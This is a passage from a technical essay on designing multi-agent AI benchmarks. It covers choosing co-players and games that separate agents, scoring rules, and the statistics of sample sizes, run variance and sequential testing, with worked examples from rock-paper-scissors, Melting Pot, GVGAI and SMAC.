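| Greenberg (winner of the second tournament) | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| PhasenBott | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random player | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1000.0 | −1610.2 |

PhasenBott wins more than Biopic on average, but one bot in the pool beats PhasenBott by 112 points per match. A benchmark that reported only the average would rank PhasenBott above Biopic, while the aggregate score, which weights the average and the worst result equally, ranks Biopic higher. Neither order is correct in general, since a designer who cares more about the typical opponent than the toughest one could reasonably choose other weights. Reporting both measures lets readers choose their own weights.

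The random player's exploitability should be zero, since nobody can beat it in the long run. The reported 9.3 is partly luck, because the measure takes the highest of many noisy averages, and the highest one is usually too high.

For other players, exploitability within the pool is often too low, because the pool may not contain the opponent that would beat them most heavily. To check this, Lanctot and colleagues trained programs to beat each bot. These programs won 420 points per match on average, compared with 316 for the most successful bot in the pool.

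The number of weak bots also matters. An agent can win up to 1,000 points per match from the bot that always plays rock. With 43 bots of equal weight, this can raise the agent's population return by as much as 23 points, while the gap between the two best bots is only 33 points. With a few more such bots, the return would depend much more on how thoroughly an agent beats hopeless opponents. Weak players help reveal large differences in skill, but they can easily dominate a comparison between the leaders.

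The pool also separated language models of different sizes. Lanctot and colleagues asked models from the Chinchilla family, released in 2022, to predict the opponent's next move, and then played the move that would beat the predicted one. The largest model had an aggregate score of 155.2, behind only three of the bots, while the smallest scored −212.9. None of the models had been trained on the task.

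### Keeping some co-players hidden

An agent may do well because it trained with the same co-players it meets in the test. Lanctot and colleagues measured this effect with IMPALA, a learning algorithm originally used for single-agent tasks. When IMPALA trained and played against the full pool, it reached a population return of about 220. When it trained on 33 bots and then faced the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130. The loss of roughly 95 points is almost three times the gap between the two best bots. Training with fewer bots may explain part of the loss, but most of it probably comes from facing unfamiliar opponents.

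The choice of opponents also affects comparisons between agents. The best learning agent in the benchmark scored 247 in aggregate, far above the largest language model, but it had trained against all 43 bots. The scores alone don't show how much of its lead would remain against new opponents.

Melting Pot, a benchmark suite from DeepMind, avoids the problem by testing agents with unfamiliar co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the basic design, in which each test scenario combines a substrate (the map, objects and rules, usually for about eight players) with a background population of other agents. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but not with the background population, and the agents cannot learn during the test.

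In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added full support for games in which players have different roles. They warn that agents that train together become increasingly specialised to one another's behaviour, so researchers who don't test them with unfamiliar co-players may mistake overfitting for progress. The main score is the average return of the evaluated agents, excluding the background players.

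The suite has two kinds of scenario, visitor mode and resident mode. In visitor mode, the background players outnumber the evaluated agents, for example to test whether a newcomer can pick up the habits of an established group. In resident mode, the evaluated agents are the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar background players. With a single visitor, every evaluated agent faces the same line-up, so the scores fit into an ordinary payoff table. In resident mode, most of an agent's co-players come from its own training group, so the line-up changes with the agent. A difference between two scores therefore reflects the quality of two groups and may not show which individual agent is better.

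The designer still chooses the hidden co-players. If they are all too strong, too weak or too similar, hiding them does not restore the benchmark's ability to tell agents apart. The method also depends on developers not using the test players in training, which is hard to verify once anyone can download them.

### Partners in cooperative games

In a purely cooperative game, all players share the same reward, and the simplest test is to pair each agent with a copy of itself. This can produce a ceiling effect even if the agents differ greatly. Suppose two partners repeatedly choose left or right and both score 1 when their choices agree. Always-Left and Always-Right never change their choice. Follower starts with left and then repeats whatever its partner did last. Over a long match, the averages are:

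| Agent | With a copy of itself | With Always-Left | With Always-Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always-Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three agents score perfectly when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the two constant players, Follower still averages 1, while the others average 0.5. Testing with unfamiliar partners shows that Follower can adapt and that the other two depend on a convention they share with their copies.

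The choice of partners matters here as much as the choice of opponents does in competitive games. With a partner that alternates between left and right, starting with right, Follower is always wrong and scores 0, while the constant players score 0.5. A pool of mostly such partners would reverse the ranking.

Melting Pot applies the same idea to purely cooperative games such as Collaborative Cooking. Lanctot and colleagues suggest testing agents with a fixed population of partners in the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Researchers could repeat such a test exactly, unlike a single trial with human partners, and they would learn more from it than from having an agent play with copies of itself.

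Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that partners can also be too good or too bad to give useful information. Every evaluated agent gets nearly full marks with a partner that can do the whole task alone, and nearly none with a partner that ruins every attempt. The best partners for telling agents apart are those whose success depends on what the evaluated agent does.

### A procedure for choosing the pool

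Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend a varied set of co-players, including random, fixed-strategy and learning players, humans, and players of both low and high ability. Few designers can include all of these at every level, so they should choose co-players based on the differences the benchmark has to detect.

1. Run a pilot. Let a few agents that are known to be weak, average and strong play against each candidate co-player. If they all score about the same against one of them, that co-player adds cost without separating the present agents. Keep it only if it is likely to separate later ones.

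2. For coarse discrimination, cover the whole range of ability, from about the level of the weakest agents to that of the strongest. Gaps of up to about 400 Elo points between neighbouring co-players are acceptable. Include more than one style of play at each level if possible, so that a single weakness does not decide an agent's place.

3. For fine discrimination, add several co-players within about 200 points of the agents under comparison and give them most of the matches. Make sure that the agents face the same co-players in the same slots equally often. If their order changes when one co-player is left out, report that along with the ranking.

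4. Keep some co-players hidden until testing is over. An agent that does much worse with these than with equally strong public co-players has probably specialised in the public ones.

5. Publish the pool with the scores. List the version, prompt, settings and weight of every co-player, and give each agent's score with each line-up as well as its average. Keep working copies of the co-players, so that later agents can face the same ones. When agents start to beat the strongest co-player almost every time, add stronger ones and let the old and new co-players play each other, so that the old and new ratings stay on one scale.

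## Choosing games and scoring rules that separate agents

Even well-chosen co-players cannot do much to separate agents if skill barely affects a game's result, or if the scoring rule discards most of that result. Once a few agents have played the candidate games, a designer can use their results to estimate how well each game separates them. Two methods are common, one from information theory and one from the analysis of exams.

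### Information gain

Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, ask how well an observer could guess which agent played a game from its result. The result doesn't help if all agents score the same, but it is nearly enough to identify the agent if each one has its own narrow range of scores.

They first describe each agent's results in a game by a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each pair of agents, they then calculate how well agent j would explain the average result of agent i:

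fit(i, j) = exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)² / (2(σ_i + σ_j)²)) / √(2π(σ_i + σ_j)²)

The fit is high when the two averages are close compared with the noise. Dividing it by the sum of agent i's fits with all agents, including itself, gives a probability:

p(j | i) = fit(i, j) / Σ fit(i, k)

This is the chance of naming agent j when the result is typical of agent i. Together the probabilities form a confusion matrix, with a row for each true agent and a column for each guess. The last step reduces the matrix to a single number, the mutual information:

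information = log₂(n) − average over i of [−Σ p(j | i) × log₂ p(j | i)]

The first term is the observer's uncertainty at the start, when all n agents are equally likely, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely agents.

For example, suppose agents A, B and C average 10, 12 and 30 points in a game, each with a standard deviation of 2:

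| True agent | Guess A | Guess B | Guess C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| B | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The observer always recognises C but is barely better than chance at telling A from B. The game provides 0.92 bits of information out of a possible 1.58. If B averaged 20 points instead, it would provide 1.26 bits. The average absolute difference between the agents is the same in both cases, so information gain is better at revealing when agents' scores are clustered.

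Stephenson and colleagues applied the measure to General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a collection of small arcade and puzzle games written for a yearly competition. They ran 27 agents on 108 single-player games and recorded 3,990,760 playthroughs, or about 1,370 per agent per game. Identifying one of 27 agents takes at most 4.75 bits. The best single game, Freeway, gave 1.89 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven agents. Four games together gave 4.23 bits and ten gave 4.68.

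These totals are probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the noise in each game's two results, the score and whether the agent won, as independent. In the game Tercio, the score alone and the win rate alone each give 1.10 bits of information, and the two figures match to eight decimal places. The score probably just records the win, so the combined figure of 1.45 bits counts the same evidence twice. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a distance measure that allows for correlated noise.

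The search for ten games started with the best one and repeatedly added the game that contributed most to those already chosen. Only five of the ten individually best games were selected. Intersection ranked third on its own but was left out, probably because it plays much like Freeway and separates the same agents. Sister Savior is not among the ten best games by score, win rate or both combined, but it was chosen fifth because it separated agents that the first four games could not tell apart. This step-by-step search is quick, but it does not guarantee the best possible set of ten.

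The list holds only for those 27 agents. Freeway might be trivial for stronger agents, which might differ clearly in games that are now too hard for every agent, so Stephenson and colleagues say it makes no sense to look for the "true" set of most discriminating games.

For a multi-agent benchmark, a designer can select games and co-players together by treating each combination of game and line-up as a separate problem. The total in bits is a poor guide to close competitors, so to see whether a game separates two particular agents, the designer has to look up that pair in the confusion matrix. The formula also needs a minimum σ, because it otherwise divides by zero for an agent whose results never vary.

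### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, describes each question (or "item") by a curve. The curve gives the chance that someone of ability θ will succeed:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability at that point. The Elo formula gives the same curve, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and the same steepness for every opponent. If a is 1, one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

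A steep curve is useful only near its own difficulty. The following table compares two games with difficulty 0, one steep (a = 4) and one flat (a = 1), by the gap they produce between two agents' chances of success:

| Abilities of the two agents | Gap in the steep game | Gap in the flat game |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 19.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 1.4 and 1.6 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 99.5 points | 63.5 points |

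For the first pair, the steep game needs only a sixteenth as many matches as the flat one to make the difference equally clear. For the second pair, it needs almost four times as many, because both agents nearly always succeed. Telling close competitors apart therefore requires steep games at the agents' own level. To tell strong agents from weak ones, the games should vary in difficulty. One steep game with difficulty 0 divides a field into only two groups, while five steep games with difficulties from −2 to 2 divide it into six. In competitive games, a designer can often adjust the difficulty by changing the opponents without changing the rules.

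Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, fitted such curves to two collections of video games. For Atari, they gathered published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 games and counted a score at or above human level as a success. They had to drop eight games because every method had the same result. Seven, including Montezuma's Revenge, were too hard, and one was too easy. For GVGAI, they used results from 23 competition entries and counted a game as a success if the agent won at least as often as it lost.

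Of the 41 remaining Atari games, 37 had positive discrimination, as did 148 of 154 versions of the GVGAI games. In the others, weaker agents tended to do better than stronger ones. The clearest example is Atari's Tennis, which had the highest estimated difficulty of the Atari games but a discrimination of −0.13. An agent can avoid losing points in Tennis by never serving, so a poor agent that does nothing can beat a better one that tries to play. A designer should look closely at such a game before counting it towards a ranking.

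Some of the estimates are too extreme to take literally. The steepest Atari curve had a discrimination of 58, which would mean that the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% within 0.08 units of ability. Results from about 40 methods are not enough to support that precision. Such an estimate probably means only that every method above a certain level of ability succeeded and every method below it failed.

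Like the information measure, difficulty and discrimination depend on which agents supplied the data. But once the curves are fixed, a designer can place a new agent on the same scale without refitting them. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend reusing the curves from one round of a competition to the next and fitting new ones when the field of agents has changed substantially.

### Games designed to reward skill

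A designer can change a game's rules until strong players do much better than weak ones, instead of choosing among existing games. Game designers say that a game with plenty to learn has skill depth. *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, 2015) proposed estimating this depth from the results of programs of different strength.

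Nielsen and colleagues had seven programs play 18 arcade games designed by people, 146 games made by randomly changing the rules of such games, and 65 games generated at random. In the designed games, the program Explorer won 45% of the time and a program that never moved won 6%. In the altered games the figures were 31% and 10%, and in the random games 26% and 18%. The contrast between designed and random games would probably have been larger if the researchers had not first removed the games in which no program ever scored, which left only 65 of the original 400 random games.

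In a follow-up, *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, the same team used the gap as a target for generating new games. They compared DeepSearch, a strong program that looks many moves ahead, with the program that does nothing, by this formula:

relative difference = |s₁ − s₂| / max(s₁, s₂)

When applied to scores and win rates, the target gave a perfect result to 12 of the 13 human-designed games tested, so it could not distinguish among those 12. The formula makes this almost inevitable because the relative difference is 1 whenever the weak program scores zero, however little the strong program scores.

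The generated games also showed that a high value guarantees little. Of the 54 games the team evolved, 46 came within 0.02 of the maximum. In one variant of Boulder Dash, a game about collecting gems in a cave, the gems no longer disappeared, so a player could stand on one for a second and then head for the exit. Another game depended largely on luck. The team blamed this partly on testing each game only six times per program. A search that compares many games on so few results will often choose one in which the strong program was merely lucky.

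In *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents*, Liu, Togelius and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to a two-player spaceship battle. They created 14,400 versions by varying speeds, reload times and the penalty for firing a missile. In each version, a program that plans ahead played 69 matches against a simple program that spins and shoots constantly. The planner's win rate ranged from 20% to 100%, and it won every match in thousands of versions.

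The score penalty for firing a missile had the largest effect. When the penalty was high, the planner could win by staying away while its opponent kept firing and ended up with a large negative score. Liu and colleagues called this "somewhat disappointing", since the wide score gap revealed little skill. In more interesting versions, the penalty was low, missiles were slow and ships were agile. The planner drifted out of range, turned to attack when it came close, and flew on.

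All these targets compare a strong player with a very weak one, so they only ensure that a game can make coarse distinctions. A designer who tunes a game to separate agents of ability −2 and 2 as widely as possible could choose a steep game with difficulty 0, which does this almost perfectly under item response theory. But if the slope a is 4, agents of ability 1.9 and 2.1 would both win more than 99.9% of the time, so the same game would be useless for choosing between two strong agents.

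*The N-Tuple Bandit Evolutionary Algorithm for Automatic Game Improvement* (Kunanusont, Gaina and colleagues, 2017) tuned another version of the space battle with a more demanding target. According to the survey *General Video Game AI* (2018), the target is the smaller of two score gaps, the one between a strong and a mediocre program and the one between the mediocre program and a weak one. Scores of 90, 88 and 10 would give a value of 2, while scores of 90, 50 and 10 would give 40. This prevents the mediocre program from scoring the same as either of the others, but the three programs are still far apart in ability.

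To tell close competitors apart, the target has to include a pair of them whose order is known in advance. One way to make such a pair is to run the same program with slightly different amounts of computation. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues matched their planner against copies with half and twice its search budget. A smaller difference, such as 10%, would make a finer target but would require many more matches for each version of the game.

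### The StarCraft maps

A testbed can also lose its power to separate agents as they improve. The best-documented example is *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC, 2019), a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is controlled by a separate agent, which sees only its surroundings and must cooperate with the others to defeat computer-controlled enemies. Researchers compare the learning algorithms that train these teams by their win rates.

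Within a few years, many of the maps had become too easy. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported win rates above 90% on seven of eight maps rated hard or "super-hard". *ConcaveQ* (2023) left out the easy and medium maps because the leading algorithms did too well on them for a clear comparison.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found a more basic weakness: a team could win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, since each map always began with the same units in the same places. They trained agents that could see only the time step and which unit they controlled, not the positions or health of friends and enemies. With the MAPPO algorithm, these agents did as well as normal ones on several maps and failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14.

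The enemy's behaviour made memorisation easier. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a lightweight version of the benchmark, changed the computer opponent's difficulty setting on three maps while holding the random numbers fixed. The scores of randomly acting agents stayed identical to at least ten decimal places. The paper concluded that enemy units follow a single scripted order to advance towards a given point and attack on the way. Differences in win rate on such maps may therefore reflect how well each algorithm memorises a sequence rather than how well its agents work together.

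SMACv2, the replacement Ellis and colleagues proposed, draws each team's units and starting positions at random before every battle. Blindfolded agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. Normal agents won about half their battles when the teams were the same size, which left plenty of room for improvement. They rarely won with 20 units against 23, so those maps had a floor effect at first.

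By 2026, SMACv2 was still separating algorithms, and so were some of the old maps. *MAGIC* (2026) compares six algorithms over five training runs each. These are the win rates on three maps, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Map | Best and worst algorithm | Second and third |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z (original) | 97.8% and 89.3% | 95.2% ± 1.8 and 94.8% ± 2.0 |
| Corridor (original) | 83.4% and 48.2% | 72.6% ± 4.1 and 64.5% ± 4.5 |
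| Protoss 5v5 (SMACv2) | 66.5% and 36.8% | 52.4% ± 4.8 and 49.5% ± 5.2 |

All six algorithms are near the ceiling on 3s5z, one of the maps that blindfolded agents could win. Corridor is one of the four maps on which blindfolded agents failed. It and the SMACv2 map both separate the best algorithm from the worst by about 30 points or more, but only Corridor shows a convincing difference between the second and third algorithms. Their gap on the SMACv2 map is smaller than the variation between training runs, and five runs are too few to settle which is better. The newer SMACv2 map is therefore good at separating strong algorithms from weak ones, but in this comparison the older Corridor map was better at separating two close competitors.

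Other results on SMACv2 are also encouraging. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found statistically significant differences between its method and all its competitors. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that agents with memory do much better than agents without it, as expected when each agent sees only part of the battlefield.

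No single benchmark has replaced the original SMAC. In SMAC-Hard, opponents can follow several scripts and switch between them at random (*MARPO*, 2025). *SLICR* (2026) uses it to test teams against both familiar and unfamiliar enemy strategies. *HLSMAC* (2025) focuses on high-level strategy instead of the control of single units. SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC that runs without StarCraft, also offers random teams. Researchers were still using it in November 2026, for example in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026).

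Newer software alone does not remove the old weakness. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Abel, 2026) audited 37 cooperative scenarios from five suites, including SMAX. In more than half, agents that reacted only to what they currently saw did as well as agents with memory. A designer can check any new game in a similar way by withholding information that should matter. If the scores hardly change, the game does not test the ability to use that information.

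### Win or loss, placement and margin

The same matches can separate agents well or badly depending on the scoring rule. A win or loss is the simplest result and often the one users care about, but it carries at most one bit of information. In Invest, one of the GVGAI games, every agent eventually loses, so the win rate provides no information, while the score provides 1.62 bits, more than the score in any other game.

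Recording only the winner, not the score margin, loses more information when matches are lopsided. Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution whose average rises with skill. If the two sides are equal, a designer who records only the winner needs about 1.6 times as many matches to detect a small change in skill as one who records margins. If one side wins 84% of the time, the factor is 2.3, and at 98% it is 7.6. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of tasks, draws the two armies in its SMAX battles at random, which can make them very unequal. It replaces the win rate with the share of enemy units destroyed, because that share can still vary for a team with no chance of winning.

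A pass mark can also hide differences between agents in tests without opponents. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three research agents on 70 consulting tasks. Between 13% and 16% of each agent's answers passed, with no statistically significant differences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same answers averaged 61.4 for OpenAI's agent, 52.6 for Google's and 38.5 for Anthropic's, and the gap between first and last was highly significant. Part of that gap comes from a rule that gives an answer zero overall if it fails completely on any one of five criteria, which happened to 41% of Anthropic's answers and 10% of OpenAI's. The size of the gap therefore depends on how heavily a user wants to penalise a complete failure.

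Ranking agents by margin can also give a different order from ranking them by wins. An agent that wins nine matches by 2 points and loses the tenth by 100 has a win rate of 90% but an average margin of −8.2. Large victories over very weak opponents can also distort an average, as in the rock-paper-scissors pool. Capping the margin limits both effects. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder conflict on SMACv2, where one algorithm earned slightly more reward than another but won about equally often. The paper treats reward as the better measure because the algorithms train to maximise it. This is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but the win rate still matters to someone who needs a team that wins.

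In games with more than two players, full placement is a useful compromise. It records the order in which players finish but not the margins between them, so one huge victory cannot dominate the average. A common model assigns places from first to last, giving each remaining player a chance proportional to their strength. Under this model, the full order of six equal players provides about 4.3 times as much information about each player's strength as knowing only the winner.

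This advantage disappears if the lower places depend mostly on luck, for example because players who can no longer win stop trying. Team games such as Secret Mafia, where a whole side wins or loses, may have no meaningful individual order. In two-player games between close competitors, many matches may end in draws, so chess testers often start from unbalanced openings.

Agents need to know the scoring rule before they play. An agent that believes only first place counts will take risks that an agent trying to avoid last place would not. If the designer scores both by placement, their scores reflect differences in instructions as well as skill. A sensible default is to score agents by the result they were told to pursue, and to also publish the margins or placements as extra evidence about close competitors.

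### When selection changes what a benchmark measures

Choosing games for how well they separate agents can distort what a benchmark measures. Suppose a designer wants to test social skill and has ten negotiation games and ten bluffing games. If current agents negotiate about equally well but differ greatly at bluffing, the ten most discriminating games may all be bluffing games. A benchmark built from those ten would separate the agents well, but it would no longer measure social skill in general.

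Stephenson and colleagues found that they could make nearly any of their agents come first by choosing suitable GVGAI games. In the space battle, the expensive missiles produced a wide gap between agents that had little to do with skilful fighting. Choosing games by how well they separate current agents would also exclude Montezuma's Revenge, which no method in the Atari data played at human level. Yet a game that every current agent fails at may be the best one for separating the next generation.

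Stephenson and colleagues reply that their small set is meant for early studies, with tests on the full collection to follow. They also point out that nobody knows whether the full collection is representative of games in general, so keeping every game does not make a benchmark neutral. This is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because selection adds another bias, towards games that happen to distinguish the agents available at the time.

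Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest finding out why a game discriminates poorly before removing it. If its results are mostly random, dropping it improves the test. If it requires an ability that few of the other games require, adding more games like it may be better.

A designer can avoid most of the distortion by first deciding which abilities the benchmark should cover and how much weight to give each, then using discriminative power only to choose the games within each ability. In the example above, the benchmark would keep five negotiation games and five bluffing games, even if every bluffing game separated the current agents better. If none of the negotiation games separates them, the designer can look for harder ones or report that the agents are about equally good at negotiating.

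The agents used to select the games should also be different from those in the final ranking. Otherwise, a game may be chosen because luck exaggerated the differences between those agents, and the same lucky results would then count in the ranking. Games that are too hard for every agent can stay in reserve, with a few matches for each new generation of agents, until some begin to win.

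## How many matches it takes

Even with well-chosen games, co-players and scoring rules, luck affects the result of every match. The number of matches a benchmark needs depends on how small a gap it has to detect and how often its designer can accept a wrong answer.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose two agents play n matches against each other, with no draws and no advantage for either seat, and the stronger agent wins each match with probability p. A statistical test of the result can find a difference between equal agents (a false alarm) or fail to detect a real one (a miss). A common convention allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. The chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the test, is then 80%.

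The calculation has three steps:

1. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one. For agents of similar strength it is about 0.5/√n.
2. Equal agents produce a win rate more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The test reports a difference beyond that limit.
3. For the observed win rate to pass the limit 80% of the time, p has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

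The gap p − 0.5 must therefore be 2.80 standard errors, or 1.40/√n, which gives:

n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 in this formula is 1.40 squared, and matches the 1.96 in step 2 only by coincidence. Combined with the Elo formula, it gives these numbers:

| Elo difference | Stronger agent's expected score | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1,500 |
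| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 30 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 12 |

Distinguishing two agents 10 Elo points apart takes about 800 times as many matches as distinguishing two agents 400 points apart. For small gaps, halving the gap quadruples the number of matches needed. If two agents 10 points apart play 100 matches, the weaker one finishes ahead about 35% of the time.

The approximation is poor for very large gaps, where an exact binomial calculation should replace it. At a gap of 400 points, nine matches are enough if the test requires at least eight wins. One of two equal agents wins at least eight of the nine 3.9% of the time, while the stronger agent does so 81% of the time. With ten matches, the test must require nine wins to keep false alarms below 5%, so power falls to 77%. From twelve matches on, power stays above 80%.

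Stricter standards cost more. For 90% power the constant 1.96 becomes 2.63, and for 80% power with a 1% false-alarm rate it becomes 2.92.

Agents that play a common opponent instead of each other also need more matches, because luck affects two separate scores. The earlier comparison of strong and weak opponents used the sum of the two agents' variances divided by the squared gap between their scores. Multiplying that ratio by 7.85 (2.80 squared) gives the number of matches each agent needs. The agents in that comparison, rated 1500 and 1600, need about 190 matches each against an opponent rated 1550 and about 3,700 each against one rated 2300. They need only 100 in total if they play each other, but those matches don't show which of them does better against other opponents.

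Researchers can calculate a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, before playing any games. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) tested whether White scores worse after the first move 1.d3 than after nine other first moves in games between chess engines. The test combined 1,800 new games with 900 earlier ones, but in simulations it had only a 36% chance of detecting a gap of four percentage points and a 24% chance of detecting a gap of three. The games covered ten first moves at three levels of strength, so only 270 began with 1.d3. For 80% power at four points, the study would have needed about 1,000 such games, or 10,000 in total. With so little power, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

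Low power also makes positive findings unreliable. In the 100-match contest between agents 10 Elo points apart, an agent needs at least 61 wins for a significant result, which implies a gap of 78 points, nearly eight times the true one. About one in five significant results would favour the weaker agent.

### What counts as one observation

The formula assumes that the n results are independent, but the same chance events can affect every player in a match. Suppose three copies of one agent play as a team against three copies of another, and each team wins or loses as a whole. After 100 matches, the first team has 300 individual results, but only 100 are independent. An analyst who counts all 300 will make the standard error too small by a factor of √3, and will find a significant difference between equally strong agents about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

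Resampling whole matches avoids this mistake. The method, called the bootstrap, works as follows for a tournament of 500 matches:

1. Draw 500 matches at random from the list, allowing repeats, and keep all the players' results from each match together.
2. Recalculate every agent's score and the differences between them.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. For each pair of agents, the middle 95% of the recalculated differences gives an approximate confidence interval for the true difference.

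Researchers who test search engines do the same with topics. Sakai (2007), in *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, resampled whole topics to compare scoring rules, because every system answers the same topics and a topic may be easy or hard for all of them.

Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a match. If two agents play the same starting position twice and swap sides, both games depend on that position, so the analyst should resample pairs of games, not single games. *Fishtest Mathematics*, which describes how the developers of the open-source chess engine Stockfish test proposed changes, treats each pair as one unit. It distinguishes five results for a pair, from two losses to two wins, which also substantially reduces the number of games needed.

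If two agents always make the same move in the same situation, they play the same game every time they start from the same position, so a thousand matches amount to one observation. More matches add information only if the starting positions vary or the game has random elements.

Resampling matches accounts for luck within the chosen testbed, but not for the choice of co-players. If a benchmark has five co-players and its designer wants to draw conclusions about opponents in general, the sample size that matters most is five, however many matches each co-player plays.

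### Variation between training runs

A learning algorithm can produce a strong agent in one training run and a weaker one in the next. More matches with a single trained copy measure that copy more precisely, but they don't show how good the algorithm usually is. With k trained copies that play m matches each, the variance of the average score is

variance = V_runs / k + V_match / (k × m)

V_runs is the variance of the copies' true scores, and V_match is the variance of a single match. Suppose the copies' true win rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. One copy playing 1,000 matches gives a standard error of 5.2 points, and 10,000 matches reduce it only to 5.0. Dividing the original 1,000 matches equally among ten copies reduces it to 2.2. A designer comparing two finished agents rather than two algorithms can leave out V_runs and use the whole budget for matches.

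Training many copies of an agent takes a lot of compute, so researchers often don't do it. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that researchers had come to rely on a small number of runs per task because they had moved to benchmarks that need more compute (cited in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026).

The scores of agents built on language models also vary between runs, even without retraining. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that agents work on alone. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two settings for randomness in the model's output. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the whole set ten times, making 60,000 attempts in all. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage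 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Runs still varied with the randomness setting at zero. Two such runs produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory solved the task.

For two agents with the same standard deviation σ between runs and a true difference of Δ, the number of runs per agent is

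n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical σ of 1.5 points, each agent needs 36 runs to detect a difference of 1 point with 80% power, 9 runs for 2 points and 2 runs for 5 points. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from one run per agent is therefore weak evidence of progress. The formula treats σ as known, so a test that estimates σ from the same runs needs slightly more of them.

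These runs all used the same 500 tasks, so the figures don't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In a multi-agent benchmark, the co-players' behaviour adds another source of random variation, so the designer has to measure σ by repeating the tournament instead of reusing the 1.5 points from programming tasks.

The formula also works for training runs. In the *MAGIC* comparison on a SMACv2 map, the second- and third-ranked algorithms were 2.9 points apart, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. If the true gap is that size, detecting it with 80% power would take about 47 training runs per algorithm, compared with the five the researchers used.

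### Stopping early

When one agent is much stronger, the result may be clear long before the planned number of matches, but stopping as soon as the difference looks significant is usually a mistake, as Miller (2015) warns in *Simple Sequential A/B Testing*. Each check of the results is another chance for a random difference to pass the significance threshold. With ten evenly spaced checks, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 19%. If two equal agents played forever, someone who checked after every match would eventually see a "significant" difference.

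A sequential test allows a look after every match because its limits take the repeated looks into account. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The designer first chooses two hypotheses, for example that the agents are equal (p₀ = 0.5) and that the first agent is 100 Elo points stronger (p₁ = 0.64). After each match, the likelihood ratio measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results so far:

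likelihood ratio = (p₁ / p₀)^wins × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^losses

The test accepts the second hypothesis when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and the first when it falls to β/(1 − α). α is the allowed chance of accepting the second hypothesis when the first is true, and β is the allowed chance of accepting the first when the second is true. If both are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

In the example, each win multiplies the ratio by 1.28 and each loss by 0.72. Twelve straight wins or nine straight losses would end the test, but it takes about 70 matches on average if either hypothesis is true. A test of fixed length with the same error rates needs about 130. For a gap of 10 points instead of 100, the sequential test takes about 6,400 matches on average and the fixed-length test about 13,000. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that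 when one of the two hypotheses is true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

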